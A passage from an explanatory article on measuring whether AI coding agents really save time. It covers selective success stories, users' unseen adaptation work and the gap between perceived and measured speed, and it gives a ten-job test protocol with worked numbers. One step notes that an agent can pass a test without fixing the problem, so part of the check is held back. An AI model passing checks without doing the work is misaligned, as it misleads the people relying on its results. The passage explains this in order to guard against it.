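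Successes mislead in the same way, and people have stronger reasons to publish them. Companies announce the rewrites that worked. Vaughan recommends persuading skeptics with a recording of an agent completing a real task from the team's own list. The recording would prove that the agent can do that task, but whoever makes it can choose the task and discard recordings that went badly.

### The user's unnoticed share of the work

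Fred Hebert, a software engineer who writes about how people keep complex systems running, argues in *The Gap Through Which We Praise the Machine* (2025) that people are very good at adapting to their tools and greatly underestimate how much adapting they do. The users behind the success stories learn to split up jobs, write down context, notice when the model is going wrong and start again, but they credit the agent with the result. Hebert takes the amount of skill this requires as a sign that the tools are badly designed.

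Anthropic's session data partly support this. In an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Both kinds of decision are work, but typing and running code is easier to see. Claude also did more per prompt for users who knew their subject. A typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's, although most of this difference disappears after adjusting for the kind of task and user.

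The large ports fit Hebert's description too. Sumner spent hours on a translation guide before the agents wrote any Rust, then days correcting their instructions. Someone who reads only that agents ported Bun in 11 days may expect an agent to do the same from a one-line request.

Benchmark scores would be harder to explain this way, because no user helps during the run, although people prepare the tasks in advance. Hebert's argument therefore shows that "the agent did it" can describe very different divisions of labor, not that agents are weak. Someone who uses the same agent without the same preparation may get much less from it.

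### Why fast output feels like progress

A programmer can watch an agent write in minutes what would take a day to type. The time spent checking and correcting the code, explaining things again, and waiting for a reviewer comes later and in smaller pieces. The people who spend that time may not be the ones who watched the agent write the code. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders told Atlassian that they spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

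People can therefore feel faster while their team finishes little more than before. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) found that more than 80% of those surveyed thought AI had made them more productive. GitKraken's *State of AI* (2026) sums up its findings as "Everyone feels faster. Almost nobody can prove it." GitKraken sells software for tracking engineering teams, so it benefits if customers think they need proof, but Demirer and colleagues' records show the same pattern, with far more code but slightly more releases.

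Teams that feel faster with AI may be right even if they can't prove it. Most didn't time their work before they had AI, so they would struggle to demonstrate a real speedup.

### Critics and users have seen different things

In *The Center Has a Bias*, software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) tries to explain why critics and enthusiasts of coding agents rarely persuade each other. He observes that many critics raise legitimate problems but have little direct experience with agents, which they know through screenshots, anecdotes, company slogans and users' accounts. Enthusiasts have the experience, but they may enjoy the novelty, want to justify the time they have spent, or generalize from the one area where agents work well for them.

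Ronacher thinks that people with a balanced view will mostly be users, because finding out where an agent helps and where it fails takes weeks. Someone who gives up after 15 annoying minutes has learned very little. People who reject agents altogether see anyone who keeps using one for weeks as a convert. Yet some of the best criticism comes from heavy users, such as Mario Zechner, who created a coding agent and is among the most vocal critics of how people use them.

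DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes research from DORA, a Google program that studies software teams, in which productivity dips for the first one to three months after a team adopts AI and then climbs. A team that gives up after a six-week trial might be measuring the dip. But models also improve during those months, so some of the later climb may come from better models rather than practice.

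People can also misjudge agents after weeks of use. The developers in METR's first trial had that much experience and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. People can learn from use that an agent forgets time zones or writes overlong fixes, because they can see each of those failures individually. But more use can't show them whether the agent saves time on balance, because they don't see how long the same work would have taken by hand.

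Ronacher accepts that people who have never tried a technology are sometimes right about it, and gives cryptocurrency projects as an example. People don't need to have used an agent to object to its security risks or its effect on jobs. Direct experience matters most for claims about what agents can do.

### How to test an agent on your own work

A fair test has to avoid the errors on both sides. It needs a current model with proper access, jobs that nobody picked for their outcome, and a record of the time that people spend. The hotel's programmer could do it like this:

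1. Take the next ten jobs from the real to-do list, without skipping any that look too hard or too easy. Write down how long each would take by hand and how many the agent is likely to complete.
2. Choose a current model in one of the main products, and note the version and the effort setting.
3. Give the agent a copy of the whole project, a command line, the tests and any facts that aren't written down in the files. Keep it away from the live system and from guests' data.
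4. Decide what will count as success before the first run, and hold back part of the check.
5. Run each job three times with the same request, starting from a fresh copy each time.
6. Record every minute spent writing the request, watching, checking and repairing.
7. Read the log of each failure. If the cause was in the setup, such as a blocked download, fix it and rerun all ten jobs, including the ones that passed.

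Holding back part of the check matters because an agent can pass a test without fixing the problem. For the billing bug, the programmer could show the agent the March weekend but withhold one from the end of October, when the clocks go back. The half-finished fix from the chat window, which ignored the UTC setting, would bill four nights for a three-night stay that October weekend.

Suppose each job takes 90 minutes by hand, and the request, the wait and the check take 30 minutes per attempt. The results might look like this, with the last column showing the average effect of giving the agent one attempt and doing the job by hand if it fails:

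| Jobs | Successful attempts | Minutes saved per job |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All 18 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 15 |
| 2 | None of 6 | −30 |

The agent passed 21 of 30 attempts, or 70%. Using it for all ten jobs would save 330 minutes (6 × 60 + 2 × 15 − 2 × 30). Excluding the two jobs it always fails would raise the saving to 390 minutes. The programmer learns more from which jobs failed than from the overall rate, especially if the two failed jobs have something in common.

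The 70% is imprecise. Attempts at the same job tend to succeed or fail together, so the thirty attempts are closer to ten independent tests than to thirty. Seven successes in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. At 30 minutes per attempt, the test would also take up to 15 hours of the programmer's time, although an automatic check would cut that a lot.

The savings in the table still depend on the programmer's guess of 90 minutes. To measure them, the programmer could estimate the time for another 20 jobs, then flip a coin for each to decide whether to use the agent. If actual times typically differ from the estimates by a factor of 1.5, this trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a speedup or slowdown of 1.7 times, and a smaller chance of detecting smaller effects. That is enough to tell whether the agent doubles the programmer's speed, but not whether it adds 10%.

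The programmer should keep all ten jobs and their checks, and run them again when a major new model comes out. The two jobs that failed every time will then be the most informative, and retrying them takes an afternoon if the programmer has saved the original requests and starting files.
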